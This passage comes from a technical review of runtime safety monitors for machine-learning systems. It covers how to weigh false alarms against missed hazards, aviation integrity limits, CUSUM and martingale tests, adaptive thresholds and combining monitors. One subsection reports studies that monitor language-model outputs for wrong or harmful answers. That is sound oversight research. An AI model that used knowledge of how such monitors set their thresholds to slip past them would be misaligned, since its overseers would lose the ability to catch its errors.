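| Missing readings | Prediction without an allowance | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Missing readings | Adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Missing readings | Adaptive allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Five other cars | Prediction without an allowance | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
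| Five other cars | Adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Five other cars | Adaptive allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The full method predicted nearly all violations, but when there were five other cars, 41% of its alarms were not followed by a violation. Predicting violations avoids alarms on data that are merely unusual, but inaccurate predictions also cause unnecessary alarms. Precision would be even lower where violations are rarer.

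Retraining also requires recordings from the new condition, so the best figures apply to conditions the system has already encountered. They do not measure how well the monitor would handle a condition the first time it occurs.

The method assumes that designers can write the safety rule as a formula and that the rule stays the same during use. A minimum distance from obstacles is easy to write as a formula, but a safety rule for a chest X-ray classifier is much harder, because whether a wrong answer harms a patient depends on what the doctors do next.

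The monitor also needs error-free data on the map, the obstacles and the car's state. When the team removed laser readings from the controller's input, the monitor still had the car's true position. On a real road, the monitor might depend on the same faulty sensor as the controller. If that sensor missed a pedestrian, the monitor would calculate that the car was at a safe distance and raise no alarm.

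## How should a designer weigh missed drift against false alarms?

A designer can weigh missed drift against false alarms by assigning a number to the harm each causes. The monitor should raise an alarm whenever ignoring an input would do more harm, on average, than responding to it. This rule needs figures that designers seldom have, so they also need separate limits on false alarms and missed drift.

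### The cost rule

Let π be the base rate of hazardous inputs, and let p_H(s) and p_O(s) be the densities of the score s among hazardous and ordinary inputs. A missed hazard causes a loss of C_M, and a false alarm causes a loss of C_F. For simplicity, assume that a justified alarm prevents all the harm and causes no loss itself.

At score s, staying silent has an expected cost proportional to π · p_H(s) · C_M. Raising an alarm has an expected cost proportional to (1 − π) · p_O(s) · C_F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

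p_H(s) / p_O(s) > ((1 − π)/π) · (C_F/C_M)

An alarm is justified when the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a score is in hazardous data than in ordinary data, exceeds (1 − π)/π divided by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Here π is the fraction of inputs that are hazardous. If 1 input in 1,000 is hazardous, (1 − π)/π is 999. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio must exceed 9.99. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the ratio only needs to exceed 0.999, so even a score that is equally common in both groups justifies an alarm.

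Equivalently, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability that the input is hazardous, given its score, exceeds C_F/(C_F + C_M). This threshold is about 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

The table applies the rule to Gaussian scores, with hazardous inputs scoring two standard deviations higher on average than ordinary ones. Losses are per 1,000 inputs, and one false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

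| Cost of a miss | Best false alarm rate per input | Detection rate | Cost with no monitor | Cost at a 5% false alarm rate | Cost at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 10% | 10 | 54 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 44% | 100 | 86 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 84% | 1,000 | 411 | 317 |

If a miss is only 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, a monitor with the usual 5% false alarm rate is five times worse than no monitor. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the best threshold flags 16% of ordinary inputs, and only about 1 alarm in 190 is justified. This calculation assumes that operators respond to every alarm in the same way. If they start to ignore alarms, the monitor prevents less harm than the table shows.

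### Unknown base rates and untested hazards

The result is sensitive to the base rate. Suppose a designer chooses the threshold in the second row, assuming that 1 input in 1,000 is hazardous and that a miss costs 100. If the true base rate is 1 in 10,000, the total cost is about 21 per 1,000 inputs with the monitor, compared with 10 without it.

Base rates for neural network failures are hard to find. Satellite navigation has historical records of satellite faults, but Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, note that no similar records exist for networks that locate the corners of a runway. They assumed that the network gets each corner badly wrong once in 10,000 images.

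The likelihood ratio is also uncertain, because p_H(s) depends on which hazards the designer considers. A team can measure false alarms on clean data, but it can measure missed detections only for the kinds of drift it thought to test. For example, it can't infer from a 95% detection rate on fog and noise how often the monitor would detect a cracked lens.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that collecting more images does not solve this, because reliable error estimates require a random sample, and nobody can list every image a camera might record and sample from that list at random. They allow some exceptions, such as all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year, which can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year.

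Their argument applies to clean test images too, so a measured false alarm rate may also be wrong. But staff can identify false alarms during use by checking each alarm, while a miss usually goes unnoticed unless something goes wrong.

### Tuning a threshold without knowing the threat

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much it helps to know the hazard in advance when tuning a monitor's threshold. They used 24 monitors that had to reject an image classifier's wrong answers, and tested each on nine threats, including unfamiliar classes, blur and adversarial attacks. They compared thresholds tuned on ordinary images alone with thresholds tuned on ordinary images plus the threat used in the test, the other eight threats, or all nine.

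The initial tuning target was F1, which combines precision and detection rate. In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every input. This can happen when most answers in the tuning data are wrong. If 60% are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 60% and a detection rate of 100%, which gives a fairly high F1 of 0.75.

The team then tried balancing the two groups before calculating F1, and also tried another target, the g-mean:

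g-mean = √(share of wrong answers rejected × share of correct answers accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat used in the test. When that threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary images alone with the g-mean produced a higher g-mean in testing than adding the other threats and tuning with balanced F1, but the two approaches tied on F1. Designers should therefore add examples of the specific hazards they expect, rather than a broad collection of unrelated ones.

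Even the g-mean does not account for base rates or for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the Gaussian example, maximizing it always gives a false alarm rate of 16% and a detection rate of 84%. With 1 hazard in 1,000 inputs, that is the best choice only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets the designer state the target directly. It can tune 19 kinds of monitor, for example to detect as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. That example, from the paper, allows false alarms on up to 30% of ordinary images, which few safety-critical systems could tolerate, but the designer can set a stricter limit. If the designer has two goals, such as detecting blur and detecting noise, the tool plots the best available compromises.

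The results also show why a requirement should specify the hazards it covers. On a network that reads handwritten digits, a monitor called GradNorm had the best AUROC, 0.89, for images with added noise. Its AUROC for images with inverted colours was 0.00, so it rated practically every inverted image as less unusual than the clean ones. Another monitor, MDS, had an AUROC of 1.00 for inverted images but only 0.62 for noisy ones.

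### Requirements a designer can write down

If the costs and base rate are too uncertain for the cost rule, a designer can start from how many alarms the operators or the mission can tolerate. Suppose a reviewer can examine 20 alarms a day and the system handles 100,000 inputs a day. The alarm budget is then 0.02% of inputs. Nuisance alarms also take up the reviewer's time, so if fog causes 15 a day, the reviewer has time for only five false alarms.

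For a vehicle or aircraft, a limit on false alarms per trip or per landing is more useful than a limit per frame, because false alarms come in bursts. The limit must cover all the monitors on board combined. The next table uses invented figures to show what a specification for a runway monitor might contain.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Alarm budget | No more than 1 false alarm in 1,000 ordinary approaches, for all monitors together |
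| Detection of named hazards | At least 99% of cases in which the network misplaces the far end of the runway by 150 metres or more |
| Maximum delay | An alarm within one second of the start of the error |
| Fallback | Abort the landing and climb, with the risk of the extra circuit included in the safety assessment |

For this alarm budget, the team needs at least 999 clean approaches to set the threshold and about 3,000 approaches without an alarm to check the finished monitor.

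A monitor's score may not separate normal inputs from drifted ones well enough to meet both the limit on false alarms and the detection requirement. If the scores for both groups are Gaussian with equal spread, their means must be 2.9 standard deviations apart to achieve 90% detection with a 5% false alarm rate, and 5.4 apart to achieve 99% detection with a 0.1% rate. If the separation is too small, the designer has to improve the score, restrict where the system operates, or find a less disruptive fallback so that more false alarms are acceptable.

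Safety standards for other equipment can help a designer choose the detection rate. Goldman and Tsotsos reproduce limits from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sorts parts into four safety integrity levels. A part used only occasionally may fail at most once in 10 uses at the lowest level and once in 10,000 at the highest. If each hazard counts as one use of the monitor, these limits correspond to minimum detection rates of 90% and 99.99%.

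A delay limit matters because monitors with the same false alarm rate can differ greatly in how quickly they detect a fault. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and walking robots. They set nearly all the detectors to raise false alarms on about 5% of clean steps. The average delay between the start of a fault and the first alarm ranged from 11 to 225 steps. At ten steps a second, that is 1.1 to 22.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 15 to 313 metres.

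Even the short delays are partly due to chance. A device that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take only 20 steps on average to raise one after the fault began. Some of the slower detectors probably took longer than this because their false alarms came in clusters with long gaps between them. A designer should therefore test the delay with the threshold set to the false alarm rate the real system can tolerate, which will usually be much lower than 5% per step.

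### Choosing the fallback

A fallback can do harm even when the hazard is real, so the cost rule has to define C_F as the harm the fallback does on an ordinary input and C_M as the net harm it prevents on a hazardous one.

Suppose an undetected hazard on a landing approach causes a loss of 1,000 units. Taking a second look with another sensor loses 0.1 units if there is no hazard and saves a net 800 on average if there is one, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.1/800.1, or about 1 in 8,000. Aborting the landing loses 10 units if there is no hazard and saves a net 990 if there is one, so it is worthwhile above 10/1,000, or 1%. If hazards occur on 1 in 1,000 approaches, the system should take the second look unless the monitor's score makes a hazard much less likely, but abort only on strong evidence of one.

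Slowing down slightly is a similarly mild response for a car and gives the system more time to collect evidence. Hard braking needs a much higher threshold. ISO 21448, a standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without a component failing, covers both unnecessary braking and failure to brake.

A second check helps only if it adds information. A sharper image or another sensor may resolve the uncertainty, but the next frame from the same camera seldom will.

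*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) measured the effects of both checking another option and having a less desirable fallback. A network searched a city scene for places where a failing drone could land. If the monitor rejected the best place, it checked the next one. If it rejected them all, the drone would switch off its motors and open a parachute where it was.

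The team gave each landing place a hazard score from 0 to 1, with 1 for any place that contained part of a road, car or building. Even without a monitor, the network's choices lowered the average score by 0.502 compared with opening the parachute immediately. The basic monitor examined each chosen place again at full resolution. The strictest version added two more checks for uncertainty.

| Images | Monitor | Unsafe places rejected | Safe places rejected | Further reduction in hazard score | Extra time per image |
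|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Second look | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| Clear | Strictest | 91.2% | 20.9% | 0.132 | 36.4 s |
| Motion blur | Second look | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 | 0.6 s |
| Motion blur | Strictest | 96.6% | 54.1% | 0.008 | 23.8 s |

The strictest monitor rejected more unsafe places but reduced the hazard score slightly less, because it also rejected more of the good places. The differences are small and the test used only 70 images, so chance may explain some of them. On brightened images, a version with one of the extra checks did better than the second look alone. But the hazard score does not include the 36-second delay, which is dangerous for a failing drone.

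Some systems have no safe way to stop. An aircraft on its final approach can climb away only if it has enough fuel and some other means of navigation. *PASS* (2026), which describes a simulator for developing vision-based landing monitors, notes that vision is especially important when satellite signals or conventional landing aids are unavailable or unreliable. In those conditions, a false alarm may deprive the aircraft of its last good source of position data. The alarm threshold should therefore depend on which fallbacks are working at the time.

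If every available fallback is more dangerous than continuing, C_M is zero or negative and the monitor should not trigger one. It can still warn the crew or record the event. A designer who discovers this during planning may need to add a backup sensor or avoid starting the operation without one.

### Separate limits in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has long had to balance the same two mistakes. An aircraft's receiver can use more satellites than it needs to calculate a position and check whether their measurements agree. This method is called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). Aviation standards limit its two kinds of mistake separately:

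- Integrity risk is the probability that the position error exceeds a set alert limit without an alert. Missed detections count towards it.
- Continuity risk is the probability of losing the service during an operation, given that it was available at the start. False alerts count towards it.

Without a continuity limit, a designer could meet any integrity limit by alerting constantly. The FAA likewise lists the probabilities of hazardously misleading information and of a false alert as separate requirements.

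For satellite-guided approaches down to about 200 feet, the International Civil Aviation Organization limits integrity risk to 2 in 10 million per approach. According to *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1*, a technical description of an advanced form of RAIM, the limit on continuity risk is 8 in a million per 15 seconds. For 150-second approaches, that allows about one interruption in 12,500. The limit covers every cause, including satellite failures, so designers allocate only a fraction of it to false alerts.

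A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 450 frames in 15 seconds. If frames were independent and each false alarm ended the approach, the entire continuity budget would allow one false alarm in 56 million frames. The OOD monitor that Dario and colleagues tested rejected 19% of ordinary runway images. A real system would not abandon a landing over one rejected image, but 19% is about 10 million times the rate that budget would allow.

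Other uses of satellite navigation have different limits. *Typical Range of Integrity Parameters*, an undated table for GPS, gives acceptable false alarm rates from 1 in about 3,300 hours to 1 in 100,000 hours. It also lists a required fault detection rate of 99.9% and a time to alarm of 6 to 30 seconds.

Even when missed detections and false alerts have separate limits, the base rate of faults affects what share of them the monitor can miss. If a dangerous fault occurred in 1 approach in 10,000, an integrity limit of 2 in 10 million would allow the monitor to miss 0.2% of faults. If faults were ten times as common, it could miss only 0.02%. The false alert limit would stay almost the same, because nearly all approaches would still be free of faults.

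Instead of stopping, a receiver can also exclude the suspect satellite and continue with the rest. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) explains that this reduces the risk of losing the service but increases integrity risk, because the receiver may exclude the wrong satellite.

### How vision-based landing borrows these limits

Researchers have adapted RAIM to cameras by treating the corners of a runway like satellites. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that estimates where each corner is in the image and how uncertain each estimate is. The monitor then works in four steps:

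1. It finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four estimated corners.
2. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position.
3. It measures each difference from the network's estimates in units of the predicted uncertainty, and adds up the squares.
4. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold chosen for the desired false alarm rate.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and fitting the position and orientation removes six degrees of freedom. If the network's errors are Gaussian and its uncertainties are correct, the total follows a chi-square distribution with the remaining two degrees of freedom. The threshold is 6.0 for a false alarm rate of 5% and 23.0 for 1 in 100,000.

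This threshold depends heavily on accurate uncertainty estimates. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its predicted standard deviations by about 20%. If the true errors were 20% larger than predicted, a threshold meant for 1 false alarm in 100,000 images would produce about 1 in 3,000. They warn that too many false alarms could make the system unusable.

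It also recommends slight underconfidence to keep the monitor sensitive to faults, but in the paper's own analysis, overestimated uncertainties make the test less sensitive. Underconfidence reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more faults.

In a test on 1,261 images, the team shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, copying a mistake the network had made. The monitor's scores clearly separated these cases from the normal ones. However, the monitor can detect only corner estimates that disagree with each other, so it raises no alarm if all four shift together in a way that fits another possible position.

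Bruvik and colleagues added a limit on missed detections. In their example, the continuity and integrity budgets are both 1 in 100,000. The continuity budget sets the alarm threshold, and half of the integrity budget covers undetected faults. At the assumed fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner, the monitor can miss at most about 1.2% of faults.

If the true fault rate were 1 in 1,000, the monitor could miss only 0.05% of faults. Above about 1.3 in 1,000, the design would fail outright, because two corners would be wrong at the same time often enough to use up the whole integrity budget, and a monitor with only four corners cannot check for double faults.

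The designer can fix the rates of missed faults and false alarms in advance by letting the size of the detectable fault vary. The monitor calculates a protection level, the largest position error that an undetected fault could plausibly cause. If this exceeds the alert limit, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. Stricter limits on both error rates raise the protection level, so the system is available less often.

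In a simulation one kilometre from the runway, the protection level for distance along the approach fell from over 400 metres with four corners to below 26 metres with 30 reference points. At two kilometres, it fell from over 700 metres with four corners to below 140 metres when another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation. The extra measurements helped far more than a looser alarm threshold would have. By a rough calculation, allowing false alarms on 5% of images instead of 1 in 100,000 would shrink the part of the protection level due to undetected faults by only about a third.

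These figures come from simulated geometry, not flights. Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require limiting the network's real fault rate and checking its uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues describe a significant gap between working systems and regulatory requirements, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on AI. They present their monitor as a step towards closing that gap and call for validation across a wide range of real conditions.

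## Which methods reduce false alarms, and what do they cost in detection?

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms in any monitor, but the monitor then misses more hazards and reacts later to the rest. In their benchmark of simulated control tasks, Mittag and colleagues set the best-ranking detector's threshold at the highest score it gave to clean validation data. Its first alarm then came an average of 272 steps after a fault began, in episodes of 334 steps.

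Other methods use several readings, several scores or the outcomes of earlier episodes. They are worth adding only if they detect more hazards, or detect them sooner, than a higher threshold would at the same false alarm rate.

### Persistence rules

A persistence rule ignores brief alarms. The simplest version alerts the operator only when the score crosses the threshold K times in a row. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) uses this rule to detect slugs, which are surges of liquid in a pipeline. With a reading every five minutes, the paper suggests starting with a K of 2 to 4. It also mentions a majority vote over recent readings, which one normal reading cannot reset.

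According to *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), when readings are roughly independent, requiring K consecutive alarms lowers the false alarm rate per step from α to about αᴷ and delays detection by at least K − 1 steps. With α = 5% and K = 3, the rate falls from 1 frame in 20 to about 1 in 8,000.

Camera frames are not independent, so false alarms come in bursts. Low sun can cause false alarms for several hundred frames, and a monitor that waits for K flagged frames before raising an alarm would need a K at least that large to ignore them. That would take about ten seconds, which is too long to wait before reacting to a pedestrian. Even Uber's one-second pause used up nearly all the time available.

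Hysteresis is a related rule with two thresholds, a strict one that starts the alarm and a lenient one that ends it. While the score is between them, the alarm does not change. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this rule in a monitor for a simulated self-driving car. The monitor checks for situations such as an ambulance approaching from behind or a stopped school bus, so it is not an OOD monitor. A large vision-language model labelled the training scenes, and a small network learned to reproduce those labels and runs ten times a second.

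The team then ran the monitor on 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, at ten frames a second. It raised false alarms on 8.29% of frames without the filter and 0.98% with it, a drop from two and a half minutes of false alarms to 18 seconds. The team counted frames rather than separate alarms, so those 18 seconds could be one long alarm or dozens of short ones.

The study does not show how the filter affected detection or delay. Without smoothing, the network recognised 94% of unsafe frames in familiar kinds of scene and 87% in new variants. The monitor caught 99.8% of whole events, but the team did not compare events caught or warning times with and without the filter.

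Hysteresis must make detection somewhat worse. The lenient ending threshold makes each alarm last longer, so hysteresis can reduce the total alarm time only if its starting threshold is stricter than the old single threshold. A stricter starting threshold delays some real alarms and prevents others. Raising the single threshold alone might therefore have achieved part of the drop from 8.29% to 0.98%.

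### Control charts

A persistence counter counts a score just over the threshold the same as one far above it, and it resets to zero at the first normal reading. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also uses the size of each deviation, adding up how far scores fall from the clean average after subtracting the allowance k. A two-sided chart keeps one total for upward shifts and one for downward shifts, and raises an alarm when either moves more than a threshold h away from zero. Designers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect.

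A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so engineers describe it by its average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. This should be long on clean data and short after a drift. For independent Gaussian readings with standard deviation σ and k = σ/2, setting h = 4σ gives an average run length of 168 readings on clean data and about 8 after a shift of one σ. Raising h to 5σ increases these to 465 and about 10, making false alarms almost three times rarer but delaying detection by about two readings.

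An ordinary three-sigma chart averages 370 readings between false alarms on clean data and needs 44 readings to detect the same shift. For a sudden three-sigma shift, it is slightly faster than a CUSUM with the same false alarm rate, taking 2.0 readings compared with about 2.5.

The next table compares the rules on independent Gaussian scores that rise by two standard deviations when a hazard appears. The last three rows have the same average wait for a false alarm.

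| Rule | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait for detection |
|---|---|---|
| One frame over the 5% threshold | 20 frames | 1.6 frames |
| One frame over a much higher threshold | 8,400 frames | 21 frames |
| Three frames in a row over the 5% threshold | 8,400 frames | 8 frames |
| CUSUM | 8,400 frames | 4 to 5 frames |

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues tested a CUSUM on medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024). They simulated a clinic that receives 100 CT images a day for 60 days, nearly all of them axial (horizontal slices through the body). Up to 1% of each day's images showed another plane in the first month, and 3% to 5% did in the second. The monitor calculated how similar each image's features were to the average training features, then averaged these similarities for the day.

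The CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 34, a day or two after the CUSUM, but on most of the following days its reading was back within the limits. The CUSUM total kept moving away from zero, while an engineer who looked at the three-sigma chart a week later could have taken its alarm for a fluke.

When the team added other kinds of images to a stream of chest X-rays, the CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day of the change. It also quickly detected children's X-rays among those of adults, but in that test it raised false alarms before the change. The team attributes these false alarms to the children's ages, which went up to 18, so some of their X-rays look much like those of adults.

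Zamzmi and colleagues do not report an average run length, and their tests could not have measured one because each included only one clean month. A chart with an average run length of 168 days would raise no false alarms in about five out of six clean months.

Daily averages also hide which images are out-of-distribution. The same features could flag 98.5% of these CT images individually, but with a false alarm rate of 11.6% per image, or about 12 a day in this clinic. The CUSUM avoids these false alarms but does not identify the out-of-distribution images, so the classifier keeps processing them until someone investigates.

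*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) compares a CUSUM with a detector that judges each burst of signal separately. Ships broadcast their identity by radio, and the paper's system recognises each transmitter by small peculiarities in its signal. An unknown transmitter should raise an alarm within 50 bursts. With both detectors raising false alarms on 5% of trials with known ships, the CUSUM caught 85.3% of unknown transmitters and the single-burst detector caught 65.9%. When the single-burst detector did raise an alarm, it needed 10.8 bursts, compared with 17.4 for the CUSUM.

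Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. With a low h, the monitor raised alarms after 5.8 bursts but gave false alarms on 13.8% of trials. A high h reduced false alarms to 1.0% of trials, but the monitor missed 37% of unknown transmitters. The delay is roughly h divided by the average evidence per burst, so a score that provides more evidence per burst shortens the delay without adding false alarms.

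Accumulating readings helps much less when the readings repeat the same information. In *TRIM*, widening the window of a 3D object detector's monitor from one frame to eight reduced the false alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4% at 95% detection.

### Tests that stay valid however often they run

A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur. A sequential test can instead limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, even if the monitor checks after every reading. Many such tests use a test martingale, which works like the wealth of a gambler who bets that the data have changed. The gambler starts with M₀ = 1, and each new reading multiplies the wealth by a factor Eₜ:

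Mₜ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ

The designer chooses the factors so that, as long as nothing has changed, each averages at most 1 given everything that came before, and the gambler cannot expect to profit from clean data. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens on clean data is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops if the wealth reaches 20, and let p be the probability of that happening. The average final wealth is then at least 20p, and it cannot exceed the starting wealth of 1, so p is at most 1/20.

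Suppose a detector flags 5% of clean inputs. One fair bet multiplies the wealth by 3 after a flagged input and by 17/19 (about 0.89) after any other, since 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 17/19 = 1. If drift raises the share of flagged inputs to 50%, the wealth reaches 20 after about six inputs. If the share rises only to 10%, reaching 20 takes about 300 inputs.

The martingale's wealth also shrinks while the data are clean. After 1,000 clean inputs, it is so small that even the large drift takes about 110 inputs to detect instead of six. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its total can't fall below zero, but for the same reason it can't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A martingale is therefore better suited to short episodes with a clear start, such as a landing, than to monitoring for drift over years.

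Frequent checks don't weaken the guarantee, but bursts of flagged inputs can break it. If only 5% of all clean camera frames are flagged, but one flagged frame makes the next very likely to be flagged too, the bet on that next frame is no longer fair.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* avoids this problem by testing a condition that already accounts for the past. A barrier certificate is a function B of a system's state that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe. If its expected next value never exceeds its current value, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the starting value of B. When a network learns B from data, this condition may be false, or may become false after the environment changes. The monitor bets on increases in B, with the factor

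Eₜ₊₁ = 1 + λₜ(B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ))

where λₜ, the size of the bet, depends only on earlier readings. The method needs no calibration set or model of the system, but it must be able to observe the state x.

In simulations with valid certificates and α = 5%, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, the highest false alarm rate for any starting state was 0.9% per episode. The 5% limit applies to one episode at a time, so a designer who wants it to cover 100 episodes together has to divide α among them.

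The designer can also make the threshold start high and fall during the episode (patient) or start low and rise (impatient). The paper tested this on a robot arm with six kinds of fault, such as commands rotated by 90 degrees or a constant push on the hand. An alarm locked the arm. The next table shows how many faulty runs left the permitted workspace.

| Threshold | Limit on false alarms per episode | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
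|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 |
| Patient | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Impatient | 27% | 19 of 180 |

The impatient threshold raised no alarms in the fault-free runs. In some of the missed cases, the arm left the workspace in 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

The test can also raise nuisance alarms, because a broken certificate does not mean the system is in danger. In one simulated system with added noise, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none of them became unsafe.

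### Is a sequential test better than one good threshold?

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared sequential tests with a much simpler rule for language-model outputs. A second model scores the output as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The team set the threshold using whole outputs, so that only a chosen share of correct or harmless ones would ever score below it, which accounts for repeated checks.

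On mathematics problems, the simple rule caught about as many wrong answers as one version of the sequential monitor E-valuator and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. Another version of E-valuator caught more wrong answers when the target false alarm rate was low, but with one language model it exceeded the 5% and 10% targets. E-valuator has to estimate its betting factors from data, and errors in those estimates are a likely cause.

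The sequential monitor caught more harmful conversations than the simple rule in one dataset and fewer in the other. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. When monitors raised false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, those that used a purpose-built checking model caught over 90% of wrong answers, while those that used the language model's own word probabilities caught about half.

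The simple rule needs labelled outputs for calibration, and like any calibrated threshold it loses its guarantee if the distribution changes.

Many systems get no labels during use. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to detect a rise in a model's errors without them. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input, then use labelled data to choose a cut-off that selects inputs with large errors while keeping the share of wrongly selected inputs below 20%. During use, the monitor tracks the share of inputs above the cut-off. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the share with large errors exceeds an upper bound on the original share plus a tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times at once, so the monitor can check after every input.

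The limit on false alarms depends on wrongly selected inputs not becoming more common during use. A shift towards inputs that look difficult but the model handles well would make them more common and could cause nuisance alarms. In the team's tests, the share of wrongly selected inputs after a shift was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

This caution makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose 10% of inputs originally have large errors and the cut-off catches 70% of them. The monitor subtracts the expected wrong selections but doesn't allow for the large errors it misses, so it can raise an alarm only when 70% of the new share exceeds 10%. That requires a share above 14.3%, however much data the monitor collects. The monitor also averages over everything since it started. If the share jumps to 30% after 10,000 inputs at the original 10%, the average takes another 2,700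 inputs to pass 14.3%.

### Thresholds that adapt after deployment

Retraining on benign examples, as in the Swahili case, removes false alarms from a group once someone has identified it. An adaptive threshold can respond to an unidentified change if the system receives the outcome of each episode.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, built such a monitor for robot arms. It predicts from the robot policy's internal values whether an attempt will fail. After each attempt, it refits the last layer of its own network to the outcome. It also moves its alarm threshold τ, but only if the attempt succeeded:

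τ ← τ + η(a − α)

Here a is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm during the attempt and 0 otherwise, α is the target false alarm rate, and η is the step size. As with the adaptive allowance of Lin and colleagues, the upward and downward steps cancel out when the false alarm rate is at its target of one in ten successful attempts.

The rule adjusts the threshold only after successful attempts, because an alarm during a failed attempt is justified. When the team adjusted it after every attempt instead, justified alarms also raised the threshold. False alarms fell from 8.2% to 0.5% of successful attempts, but the share of failures flagged fell from 94% to 29%.

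The 94% overstates the monitor's performance because it includes alarms that came very late. Every failed attempt in the simulation ran until the time limit, so a simple timer could have flagged every failure with a false alarm rate of 10.1%. A better measure is how many failures the monitor flags before the time at which the shortest successful attempt finished. On the main test suite, the adaptive monitor flagged 48% of failures by then, with early false alarms on 7.3% of successes. A version that adjusted its threshold but did not refit its network flagged 39%, with early false alarms on 9.0%.

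Across the simulated test suites, the overall false alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9%, close to the 10% target. It rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and object colour changed together. The version that did not refit its network had rates of 14% to 28% under the same conditions.

The robot failed 45% to 78% of its attempts under this double change, which left few successes for correcting the threshold. The mathematical guarantee is too loose to help with so few. It keeps the false alarm rate within 21/N of the target after N successes, which is about 2 percentage points for 1,000 successes but 84 for 25. Refitting the network on so many failures may also have raised the scores of successful attempts.

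Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robots, but they do not report a false alarm rate for these because each test had only five calibration attempts, too few for a 10% target. Refitting helped the monitor rank attempts after the robot switched to a new task or policy, raising the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.66. Before any switch, refitting lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56, because the few new outcomes added more noise than information.

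The monitor in these tests never stopped the robot, so the team always learned whether an alarm was false. If every alarm stopped the robot, the only successes left would be those without an alarm. Each would lower the threshold a little, so the false alarm rate would keep rising. The team replayed attempts as if half of the alarms had stopped the robot and found little effect on the ranking, but they withheld the missing outcomes only from the network and still used them to set the threshold. A designer could avoid the problem by letting some attempts continue after an alarm, if that is safe, or by having a person judge whether each stop was necessary.

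### Combining monitors

Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but it also reduces detection. Suppose each monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% and detects 64% of hazards, and their scores are independent. If both must agree, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25% and detection falls to 41%. If an alarm from either is enough, detection rises to 87%, but the false alarm rate rises to 9.8%.

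These figures do not show which rule is better, because the false alarm rates differ. In the next table, the thresholds give every rule a total false alarm rate of 5%. The either-monitor rule therefore needs a stricter threshold for each monitor, much as in the Bonferroni correction. The scores are Gaussian, and a hazard raises either one score or both by two standard deviations.

| Rule | Detection if the hazard raises both scores | Detection if it raises only one |
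|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 64% | 64% if it is the right monitor, otherwise 5% |
| Alarm from either monitor | 77% | 53% |
| Alarm from both monitors | 80% | 20% |
| Sum of the two scores | 88% | 41% |

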